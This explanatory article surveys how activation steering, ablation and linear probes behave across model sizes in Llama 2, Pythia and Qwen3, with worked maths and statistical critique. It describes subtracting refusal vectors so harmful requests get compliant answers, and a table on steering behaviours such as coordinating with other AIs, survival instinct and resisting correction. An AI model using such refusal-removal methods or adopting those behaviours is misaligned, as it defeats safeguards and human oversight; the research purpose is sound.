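# Irregular steerability across model sizes within one model family

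## How steering and probing are measured across model sizes

The steerability of a language model is how much a given intervention on its internal activations changes its behaviour in the intended way. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input text and output. Researchers add a vector to them to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, remove a direction from them to see whether a behaviour depends on it, or fit a simple classifier that predicts a property from them, such as whether a statement is true. None of these methods requires retraining the model, so using them for control and monitoring takes little compute.

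Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and people with a method that works at 7 billion parameters want to know how well it will work at 14 or 70 billion. In published comparisons, success often rises at one step in size and falls at the next. The meaning of this pattern depends first on what each study measured.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,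 a survey of research on model internals, layer ℓ does this:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum h is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because each layer only adds to this sum, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 14 stays in it, and every later layer receives it.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that h has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Sizes within one family typically differ in the same way, so a direction found in a small model usually has the wrong length for a larger one. Researchers have to derive a new direction at each size and usually choose a new layer too. Comparisons across sizes therefore compare the results of repeating one procedure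 on each model, and the procedure can go better or worse at any size.

### Steering, ablation and probes

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here α sets the strength and d is the steering vector. Researchers most often compute d as a difference of means, subtracting the average activation on prompts that do not show the behaviour from the average on prompts that do. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built theirs from multiple-choice questions, recording the residual stream once with the matching answer and once with the other answer. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues regard that as a useful approximation in some settings but not a general law.

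Suppose the behaviour is formal language and activations have only two dimensions. Two formal prompts give activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two casual ones give (1, 0) and (3, 2). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so d = (3, 4). If a new prompt has activation h = (1, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 4). Suppose also that the rest of the network applies a fixed weighting, so that the model's preference for a formal next word over a casual one equals 0.4 times the first coordinate plus 0.2 times the second. Steering then raises that preference from 0.8 to 1.8.

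Real networks follow this straight-line picture only for small α. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the strength on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and found that preference for the target concept at first rises about linearly, then bends, then flattens out. The model's ability to produce coherent, on-topic text peaks near α = 0 and declines as the push gets stronger. A single reported "steering effect" is thus one point on a curve, and the same α can fall on the steep part in one model and on the flat part in another. (The residual stream is also longer in some models than in others, which is why some studies state the strength as a fraction of the residual norm, the length of h.)

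Studies also differ in how they score the result. Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, measure it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a line. They call the slope of that line steerability, which is narrower than the word's general sense. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mostly used a single strength and recorded the change in the same logit difference. They also counted the inputs that moved the wrong way. On Llama-2-7B-chat, about a third of all samples did, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The average effect doesn't show this share, so if the average falls from one model size to the next, steering may have become weaker on every input, or it may have stayed strong but moved more inputs the wrong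 way.

Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. With d rescaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·d)d

where h·d, the projection, is how far h extends along d. In the example the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the projection of (1, 2) on it is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along d at all, and the preference for formal words drops from 0.8 to −0.08. In practice one subtraction may not be enough, since later layers can write the direction back in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, therefore project it out at three points in every layer.

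Adding a direction tests whether more of it produces the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour needs it. If ablation changes the behaviour, either something in the removed direction mattered or the removal damaged something else. A lack of change doesn't show that the direction was irrelevant, because the model may still hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

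A linear probe uses a model's activations without changing them. It computes a score w·h + b from an activation h. Researchers fit the weights w and offset b on labelled examples, then test the probe on held-out examples. They usually measure its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and the negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

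AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores. If every activation in a model were multiplied by ten, a refitted probe would do just as well, but a steering vector of fixed length would be a tenth as large relative to the residual stream. Probe results are therefore easier to compare across model sizes than raw steering results. However, AUROC cannot exceed 1, so improvements near the top look small. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) instead plots the error, 1 − AUROC, which halves when AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

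For both steering and probing, trying thirty layers and reporting the best one on the same data inflates the score. Held-out selection avoids this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can read a property perfectly from a model's activations even when the output does not depend on that property, so a good probe does not guarantee a strong steering effect. Suppose the toy example has the same four prompts and the same direction d = (3, 4), but the rest of the network weights the coordinates by 0.8 and −0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. A probe along d still ranks both formal prompts above both casual ones, so its AUROC is 1. Steering now changes the preference by 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4) = 0, and ablation also has no effect.

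In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered for the task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the prompt tells the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the activations down into 16,384 learned features and ranked them separately by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The two top lists shared only about 12% of their entries. Ablating shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6% for features only on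 the probe's list and 1% for random features. The study covers one model and one narrow task, but the order of these effects held across five random seeds and on held-out data.

The mismatch can also concern the layer or the direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not show which layer to steer. The largest effect of intervening at a single layer came at layer 5. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, probe weights and difference-of-means vectors sorted medical errors into three classes about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is about a third), although they pointed in clearly different directions. Classification accuracy therefore gave no basis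 for choosing between them as d.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes an explanation similar to the toy example, in which steering works to the extent that the direction lines up with the final step that turns the residual stream into output scores. In its tests, concepts were present at earlier layers but their directions did not line up with that step, and steering there had no effect. Steering worked only at late layers, at layer 22 of a Gemma model and layer 13 of an OLMo model.

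How readable a behaviour is and how steerable it is can still be related. Braun and colleagues compared 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat and found that those with better-separated activations along the steering vector were easier to steer. Because this pattern holds across behaviours within one model, it doesn't show that a behaviour becomes more steerable when a larger model represents it more readably. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three claims: that a probe works on data like its training data, that it still works when the inputs change, and that the model acts on the signal. As model size increases, results can change smoothly for one of these claims and irregularly for another.

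Some purposes require only the first claim or only the second. For example, a monitor that flags dangerous requests needs a direction that detects them accurately, whether or not the model uses that direction.

### What a model family is

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name and generation in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Ordered by parameter count, the models form a size series. Size is almost never the only thing that varies across a series. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, describe the Qwen3 sizes as "separate training runs rather than one model rescaled" and warn that a trend across them is not a controlled effect of parameter count. Aamir and Bin Adil also treat their five Qwen2.5 models as separately pretrained. The Llama models they study are less independent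 of one another, since the 1B and 3B versions derive from the 8B.

Each point in a size series mixes the effect of model size with the effects of any differences in data, architecture or training stages, random variation from a single training run, and measurement error.

### What an irregular curve proves

A series is non-monotonic if it neither always rises nor always falls. The word sounds like a finding, but a series with no pattern in it will usually deserve it. Suppose size has no effect at all and only noise decides which model scores highest, which second, and so on. Then k sizes can come out in k! orders (k × (k−1) × … × 1), all equally likely if the noise is alike at every size and there are no ties. Exactly two of those orders are monotonic, the fully rising one and the fully falling one. The probability of a perfect order is

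2/k!

which is 1/3 for three sizes, 1/12 for four, 1/60 for five and 1/360 for six. With five sizes and no effect whatever, 59 series in 60 are non-monotonic. On average two of the three middle points will be peaks or dips.

Noise alone can produce an irregular curve, but so can a real trend combined with noise. If the true score rises at every step by one standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is normally distributed, any two neighbouring sizes still have about a 24% chance of appearing in the wrong order. Across five sizes, that makes roughly one false reversal per series on average. Short series can also suggest a trend where none exists. With no real trend, three sizes would still appear in perfect rising or falling order one time in three, so such an order is weak evidence of a scaling trend. A perfect order across six sizes is hard to attribute to chance.

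To show that steerability drops between two model sizes, a researcher has to test the difference between those two models. Suppose an intervention succeeds on 70 of 100 test prompts at one size and on 60 of a separate 100 at the next. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so the ten-point drop is only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 prompts at each size, the same drop would be 4.7 standard errors. If the researcher chose the biggest drop after seeing the whole curve, the test also has to account for the other drops they could have chosen.

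Even a drop that passes such a test shows only that these two released models differ. Using more prompts reduces the error in measuring each model, but it doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training a model of the same size more than once.

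## Refusal steering in Llama 2 and concept steering in Pythia

Larger Llama 2 models were harder to steer in one study of refusal, while larger Pythia models were on average easier to steer in a study of simple concepts. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 as a general-purpose family, and the research group EleutherAI built Pythia for scientific comparisons across sizes. Both trends could be real, since the studies cover different behaviours and almost entirely different sizes, but neither trend is as regular as the headline results suggest.

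### Refusal in Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition, which builds difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice questions, as Tan and colleagues did. Their questions each contained a harmful request and two lettered answers, one refusing and one complying. They computed a separate vector at every layer, added or subtracted it at that layer alone, and recorded how the model's rate of choosing the refusing answer changed.

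The effect peaked about 0.4 of the way through the layers. Subtracting the vector, which makes refusal less likely, changed the answers more than adding it did at all three sizes. The peak effect also shrank as the models got larger, and Ali and colleagues summarise the decline with a fitted curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. It has three adjustable constants and only three data points, so it would fit closely whether or not the true relationship is exponential. A parabola in the logarithm of size passes through the same three values, but has a minimum of about 0.03 near 31B. Measurements from a 34B model could have distinguished the two curves. Meta trained one, but Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they held it back because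 they lacked time to test its safety sufficiently.

The exponential also fails for models smaller than about 2.3B parameters, where it predicts an effect greater than 1. A change in a proportion cannot exceed 1.

Without the curve, the results drop sharply from 7B to 13B, then barely change as model size increases fivefold. Even if size had no effect, three models would appear in descending order one time in six by chance.

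### A check on the step from 7B to 13B

The method and the refusal questions come from earlier work, so the first step can be checked. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered the 7B and 13B chat models on seven behaviours, with 50 test questions for each. They report the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour with the steering vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added. In the table below, "range" is the probability with the vector added minus the probability with it subtracted, and "rise" is the probability with it added minus the probability without steering.

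| Behaviour | Range, 7B | Range, 13B | Rise, 7B | Rise, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Accepting correction | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Hallucination | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Refusal | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

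The range is smaller at 13B for six behaviours and the same for survival instinct. This supports a real difference between the two models that extends beyond refusal. For refusal, however, the range shrinks by only about a third, while the fitted curve drops by more than half.

The increases from adding the vector are more mixed. Hallucination and the preference for immediate reward rose more at 13B than at 7B, probably in large part because the models started from different levels. Without steering, the 7B model already gave the hallucinating answer a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.54 at 13B, so the larger model had much more room to rise.

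The choice of layer also favours the smaller model. Both models were steered at layer 13, which was the best layer at 7B, but the best layer at 13B was usually 14 or 15. Some of the apparent loss of steerability could therefore come from steering the 13B model at the wrong layer. Ali and colleagues avoid this problem by trying every layer in every model. They choose the best layer and score it on the same test questions, which inflates the scores. This should inflate larger models' scores more, because they have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck, and so should make the decline they found look smaller.

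The figures from Panickssery and colleagues also help explain why subtracting the refusal vector has the larger effect. At 7B, the probability of the refusing answer started at 0.74. Subtracting the vector lowered it by 0.32, and adding the vector raised it by 0.15, but it could only rise by 0.26. As a share of the available room, the upward change was larger (58% against 43%). Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, had already pushed these models close to maximum refusal, but they did not compare them with models that lacked this training. In log-odds, however, which stretch out differences near 0 and 1, the downward change at 7B is still somewhat larger.

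### Do later layers drown out the vector?

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows the layer where it is added. They compare the vector to a single thought, which matters less in a longer process of thinking.

The results don't fit the drowning-out explanation well. The 7B, 13B and 70B models have 32, 40 and 80 layers. If the vector enters 0.4 of the way through, about 19, 24 and 48 layers follow it, which is an increase of about a quarter from 7B to 13B and a doubling from 13B to 70B. Drowning out should therefore produce the bigger loss between 13B and 70B, but nearly all of the loss in the fitted curve comes between 7B and 13B.

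Other vectors keep working in large Llama 2 models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) adds vectors that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and measures how often the model then performs the task without examples. Across six tasks, the results were largely consistent from 7B to 70B. The vectors generally worked best in early to middle layers, so they too had many layers to pass through. Refusal vectors may still be drowned out, but these results are evidence against a general rule that vectors lose their effect in deeper models.

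A large model might correct itself partway through a steered response. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports successful explicit restarts in only 3.8% of steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B and under 1% from smaller models. The study could not separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture or training.

A simpler possibility is that the steering vectors were too weak for the larger models. Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector from the average difference between refusing and complying activations, and Wu and colleagues warn that raw strengths like this are not comparable across model sizes. Ali and colleagues' results show that vectors scaled this way have less effect at 13B and 70B. Trying stronger vectors in the larger models, which they list as future work, would test this explanation.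 Stronger vectors might restore the effect, or they might damage the model's text first.

All the Llama 2 sizes were pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues also describe differences in the chat training that followed, which strongly shapes refusal. In one stage, they sampled several answers to each prompt and trained on the one that a scoring model rated highest. Only the 70B model generated its own answers for this stage, and the smaller models were trained on the 70B model's answers. The penalty for drifting from the earlier version of the model was also half as strong at 70B as at 7B and 13B. These differences make the 70B result hard to interpret, but they cannot explain the fall from 7B to 13B, because those two models were treated the same in both respects.

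### Concepts in Pythia

The main claim of *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* is that a direction steers well when it lines up with the model's final output step. The paper also reports results for five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts are pairs of alternatives such as Europe and Asia, metal and wood, or hot and cold. Each pair has two possible one-token answers, with about 88 prompts for each. The Pythia tests use 23 of the original 25 pairs, because Pythia splits one answer word in each of the other two into several tokens.

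The study scores readability with a quantity called A_lin. To compute it, the researcher applies the model's final conversion into next-token scores at an earlier layer and checks whether the correct answer comes out on top:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top-scoring token in W·norm(h(ℓ)) is the correct answer

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is its output matrix. If the correct word ranks first for 50 of 200 prompts at a layer, A_lin at that layer is 0.25. A concept's peak A_lin is its highest value across all layers.

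This is a stricter test than a probe because nothing is trained and the concept has to be in the form the model's output step uses. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe sorted arithmetic prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, while A_lin stayed at zero through layer 19 and rose to 0.69 at layer 23.

The steering effect, ΔP, is the probability of the target word with the steering vector added, minus its probability without it. If steering raises the probability of "Asia" from 0.20 to 0.30, ΔP is 0.10. The table combines the study's averages over the 23 concepts with the number of layers in each model.

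| Model size | Layers | Mean A_lin | Concepts with peak A_lin above 0.1 | Mean ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 16 | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 |

The study labels a concept "steerable" if its peak A_lin is above 0.1. The number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 and levels off after 2.8B. But this threshold measures how readable a concept is. Although peak A_lin correlates closely with the steering effect across concepts, particularly in the larger models, a concept can pass the threshold and still barely respond to steering. In Gemma-2-2B, the distinction between even and odd numbers had a peak A_lin of 0.27 and a ΔP of only 0.006.

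The steering effect grows less regularly than readability, which improves at every step. Mean ΔP is about 3.4 times as large at 6.9B as at 160M, and the study describes this growth, too, as levelling off after 2.8B. But the effect had already reached 0.038 at 410M, before falling to 0.022 at 1B and climbing back to 0.037. All of the net growth therefore came between 160M and 410M, with none over the next seventeenfold increase in size.

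The dip at 1B may depend on very few concepts. The average over 23 concepts fell by 0.016, which is a total of about 0.37 across all of them. The most steerable of these concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Europe versus Asia, had a ΔP of 0.198, so the whole dip would appear if two concepts of that strength lost their effect.

### What Pythia controls

The Pythia models lack several of the differences that complicate comparisons between Llama 2 sizes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained every size on the same text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens and with the same batch size. All the models use separate matrices for reading input tokens and scoring output tokens, and none has chat training that could vary by size. If a 1B Pythia model steers less well than a 410M one, different training text can't be the reason.

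The models differ in shape and in learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Depth doesn't rise steadily with model size. The 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model only 16, although the 1B model's residual stream is twice as wide. As model size increases, mean ΔP and the number of layers rise, fall and rise again at the same points. With five models this could easily be a coincidence, and the 2.8B model has more layers than the 410M model but a smaller effect. Still, depth might explain the dip better than parameter count does. Its effect would be the opposite of drowning out, since the deeper model is the more steerable one here.

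Chance in training is another possible explanation, because the original Pythia suite has only one training run for each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added nine runs with different random starting points and data orders at each of five sizes up to 410M. Average accuracy was mostly stable, although two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers with sudden spikes in training loss. Runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, even when their average accuracy was similar. This suggests a single concept could be easy to steer in one run and hard in another. The study did not test steering and has no extra runs at 1B, so it can't show whether the gap between 410M and 1B is larger than the variation between runs.

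### Why the trends could point in opposite directions

The Pythia series ends at 6.9B and the Llama 2 series begins at 7B, so both studies could be right if steerability rises up to about 7B and then falls. Testing this would require steering the same behaviour with the same procedure in one model family that covers both size ranges.

Part of the growth across Pythia may also reflect knowledge that the larger models gained. A small Pythia model may not know the answers to many of the prompts, which would leave little for a steering vector to bring out. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that A_lin was zero for arithmetic in two models of other architectures, neither of which could do arithmetic. Llama 2 shows no such gain for refusal, since the 7B model already gave the refusing answer a probability of 0.74 without steering, close to the 0.78 at 13B.

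The interventions also act at different depths. Refusal steering in Llama 2 worked best before the middle of the network, where many later layers could still weaken or redirect the vector. Concepts like those tested in Pythia usually become readable to the output step only in the last quarter of the layers, where steering affects the next word almost directly. If extra layers do weaken a vector, they should weaken refusal steering much more than concept steering.

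Finally, averaging over many concepts hides how differently they respond. In Gemma-2-2B, ΔP ranged from zero to 0.198 across the concept pairs. A researcher who tracked only one pair across the Pythia sizes, as Ali and colleagues did with refusal in Llama 2, could have found a different trend from the average.

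## Concept steering in Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B

The same models can seem more steerable with size, less steerable, or neither, depending on how researchers apply the steering vector and score the result. Wu and colleagues showed this by steering five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family towards simple concepts such as Paris. With common default settings, the effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they set the strength relative to each model's activations but used one layer and one relative strength for all five models, the effect rose and fell irregularly with size. When they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, they found no clear trend.

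All five are base models, so they lack the chat training that complicates the Llama 2 results. They still differ in more than size. For example, only the smaller ones use tied embeddings, where the same matrix converts input tokens to vectors and scores output tokens.

### How the study scores a concept

Wu and colleagues built a steering vector d for Paris by averaging the residual stream over a few Chinese and English sentences about the city and subtracting the average over ten neutral sentences. They then added the vector while the model processed neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is".

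The default procedure adds d at one fixed layer, with the same coefficient in every model, and measures how much more probable the first token of the target word becomes. This gain increased with each step up in model size. Five models would fall in this order by chance only once in 120 times, so the increase probably reflects something real about the models or the procedure.

A gain in one word's probability doesn't show that the vector is specific to the concept. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each concept with another of the same general kind, such as Paris with Tokyo, and measured the change in

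log p(T) − log p(C)

where T stands for words linked to the target (Paris, France, Eiffel, French) and C for words linked to its partner. If steering raises p(T) from 0.02 to 0.10 and p(C) from 0.02 to 0.03, the difference grows by ln 5 − ln 1.5, or about 1.2. If steering makes both five times as probable, the difference stays the same.

They added two controls. Steering with the partner's vector must push the difference the other way, and steering with random vectors must not raise it. The random vectors test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The pass rate is the share of concepts for which the target vector works and both controls behave as required, judged against results for shuffled or made-up concepts.

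| Model size | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | Pass rate, held-out selection | Mean effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

### One coefficient, different doses

Adding αd to an activation h moves it by α‖d‖, where the double bars mean length. As a fraction of the activation's length, this is α‖d‖/‖h‖. Both lengths vary irregularly across the Qwen3 sizes. With α = 1, the fraction ranges from 0.12 to 0.27, so the same α can move activations more than twice as far, relative to their length, in one model as in another.

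*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), a study of how models represent spans of time, reports an average residual norm at the last layer of 3,016 in Qwen3-1.7B, 670 in the 4B model, 1,453 in the 8B and 1,887 in the 14B. A vector of length 200, added there with a coefficient of 1, would be about 7% of the residual norm in the 1.7B model (200/3,016) and about 30% in the 4B model (200/670). That is four and a half times as large relative to the norm, which alone might make the 4B model look more steerable. Real steering vectors usually differ in length too, and they tend to be longer where the activations they come from are longer. This probably explains why the range that Wu and colleagues found is narrower.

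The dose also changes with the layer. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation norms increase with depth in every model tested, and that the growth pattern differs even between models in the same family.

Wu and colleagues correct for this by rescaling d to length 1, written d̂, and setting the strength as a fraction c of the residual norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

With c = 0.1, the push in the example has a length of about 302 in the 1.7B model and 67 in the 4B model, which is 10% of the norm in both. Other researchers use the same kind of unit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this formula because a single fixed coefficient would be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) keeps ordinary coefficients but reports each as a fraction of the average residual norm.

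Steering by the same fraction of the residual norm is not necessarily equally strong in every model, though. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that processes images and text, argues against measuring steering strength in units of the residual norm. In that model, the residual norm was about seven times the length of the steering vectors, which measure the difference between emotional and neutral inputs. Steering by one full norm would therefore add about seven times that difference and would probably produce broken text. In Qwen3, c = 1 is likewise roughly four to eight times the natural difference between concept and neutral sentences.

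A raw coefficient of 1 moves an activation by exactly the average difference between the two kinds of text in that model. Gupta and Shenk used this type of scale, with 0 for a short time span and 1 for a long one. The strength needed to switch a probe's reading from short to long was about the same at all four Qwen3 sizes, although the switch tended to be sharper in larger models. They measured the probe's reading at the last layer, so the result may not carry over to what the models write.

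A few extreme values can also distort the norm. The LessWrong post *internal state control is a general property of llms* describes a handful of entries in Gemma 3's residual stream that are far larger than the rest. If those entries make up most of the norm, a dose of 10% of the norm could be very large relative to the other entries. The post found no such problem in Qwen3. Wu and colleagues say that their unit makes models more comparable but doesn't guarantee that a given dose has the same functional effect.

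### Too weak, then too strong

Even after rescaling, no single strength suits every model. When Wu and colleagues increased c from 0 to 8, the effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength that differed between models, and then fell. At any fixed strength, one model may therefore be short of its peak while another is well past it.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) traced this shape to two opposite failures. They steered Qwen3-1.7B and two other small models towards 150 concepts, and had another model judge whether each response expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. As strength increased, fewer responses lacked the concept but more became incoherent, so successes rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked differed a lot between concepts and was often narrow. Across all the strengths they tried on Qwen3-1.7B, difference-of-means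 vectors succeeded in only 19% of cases.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same pattern for personality traits. As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting or style, however, benefited from stronger steering.

Stronger steering can make a target word less likely even without a general breakdown. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that in a simplified transformer, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. Suppose "the", "Paris" and "Eiffel" are the only possible next words, with logits of 3, 0 and −3, and each unit of strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to them, respectively. The probability of "Paris" starts at about 5%, reaches 33% at a strength of 3, and returns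 to about 5% at a strength of 6, because "Eiffel" now has the highest logit.

This can't fully explain the curve in Qwen3, because Wu and colleagues score a difference between log-probabilities. In the example, the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "the" grows by 1 with every unit of strength. Such a difference can shrink only if the layers after the intervention respond differently to strong steering than to weak steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to strong steering degrading the model's output overall.

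### Which layer

The effect also depends heavily on the layer. It grew with depth and peaked about 0.8 of the way through the network, much later than the best layers for refusal in Llama 2. The fixed setting in the table used a layer two thirds of the way through, with strength c = 1. That layer was too early for every model, which generally lowered the scores, and differences between models in the best strength made the scores more uneven.

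Chance could account for much of the rest. The fixed-setting pass rates correspond to 4, 7, 2, 4 and 2 of the eight concepts in the study's initial analysis. If all five models had the same true pass rate and the results were independent, differences at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. Taken alone, the fall from seven concepts at 1.7B to two at 4B has a probability of about 4%, but that figure isn't adjusted for singling out the largest of the four changes between successive sizes. The irregular curve is therefore weak evidence of real differences between the models, even at that one setting.

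### Choosing the layer and strength on held-out concepts

The operating point is the combination of layer and strength. To choose it fairly, Wu and colleagues expanded the set to 24 concepts and divided them into four groups. For each model, they tried all 15 combinations of three layers and five strengths. They picked the combination with the largest average effect on three of the groups, scored it on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

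Held-out selection also makes it matter less whether researchers express steering strength as a raw coefficient or as a fraction of the norm. If each model gets its own best strength from a wide enough range, the units only determine which strengths are in the grid.

Raj's results suggest that this kind of selection is reliable. Raj tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, chose each operating point on one part of the data and then kept it fixed. The gains on new data had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the gains during selection. However, when Raj also required that scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fall by no more than one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen operating points met both requirements on new data.

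Wu and colleagues set no such limit on damage, and their grid may favour strengths that are too high for practical use. In a demonstration on Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards Paris with c = 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and kept it fluent. At c = 0.35, the text collapsed into repetitions of "Parisian". The lowest of the five strengths in the Qwen3 grid is 0.25, and the other four are all above 0.35. A large effect on word probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can still write sensibly about the concept.

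The layer at 0.8 of the model's depth was selected for every model, but it was the deepest of the three candidates, so a deeper layer might have worked better. A separate test at c = 1 included a layer at 0.9, and the best layer was again at around 0.8.

With held-out selection, pass rates ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, and the mean effect was clearly positive in all five models. This correction to the procedure removed the steady rise across model sizes, but the effect still varied with size. It fell from +17.2 at 1.7B to +6.9 at 4B, then rose to +13.2 at 8B.

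The choice of concepts could matter as much as the choice of models. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was +20.4 for objects and +17.4 for people but only +7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom. This gap is larger than the one between the most and least steerable of the five sizes. Many of the sentences used to build the vectors contain the concept's name, which is also one of the words the study scores, so some of the effect may come from promoting that word rather than the idea. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out the names as a further test.

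### What the slope leaves open

To test for a trend, Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effect against the logarithm of model size. The slope was +0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, that amounts to a total rise of 1.4, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The average effect is about 12, so the data are consistent with both no trend and a moderate rise of about a quarter. Wu and colleagues make the same point, and estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

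That interval is probably too narrow for a conclusion about size in general. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the concepts, so it reflects how much the slope depends on the choice of concepts but not the variation between training runs. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, +0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, because there are so few averages and they are scattered widely around the line. A strong trend in either direction is therefore still possible.

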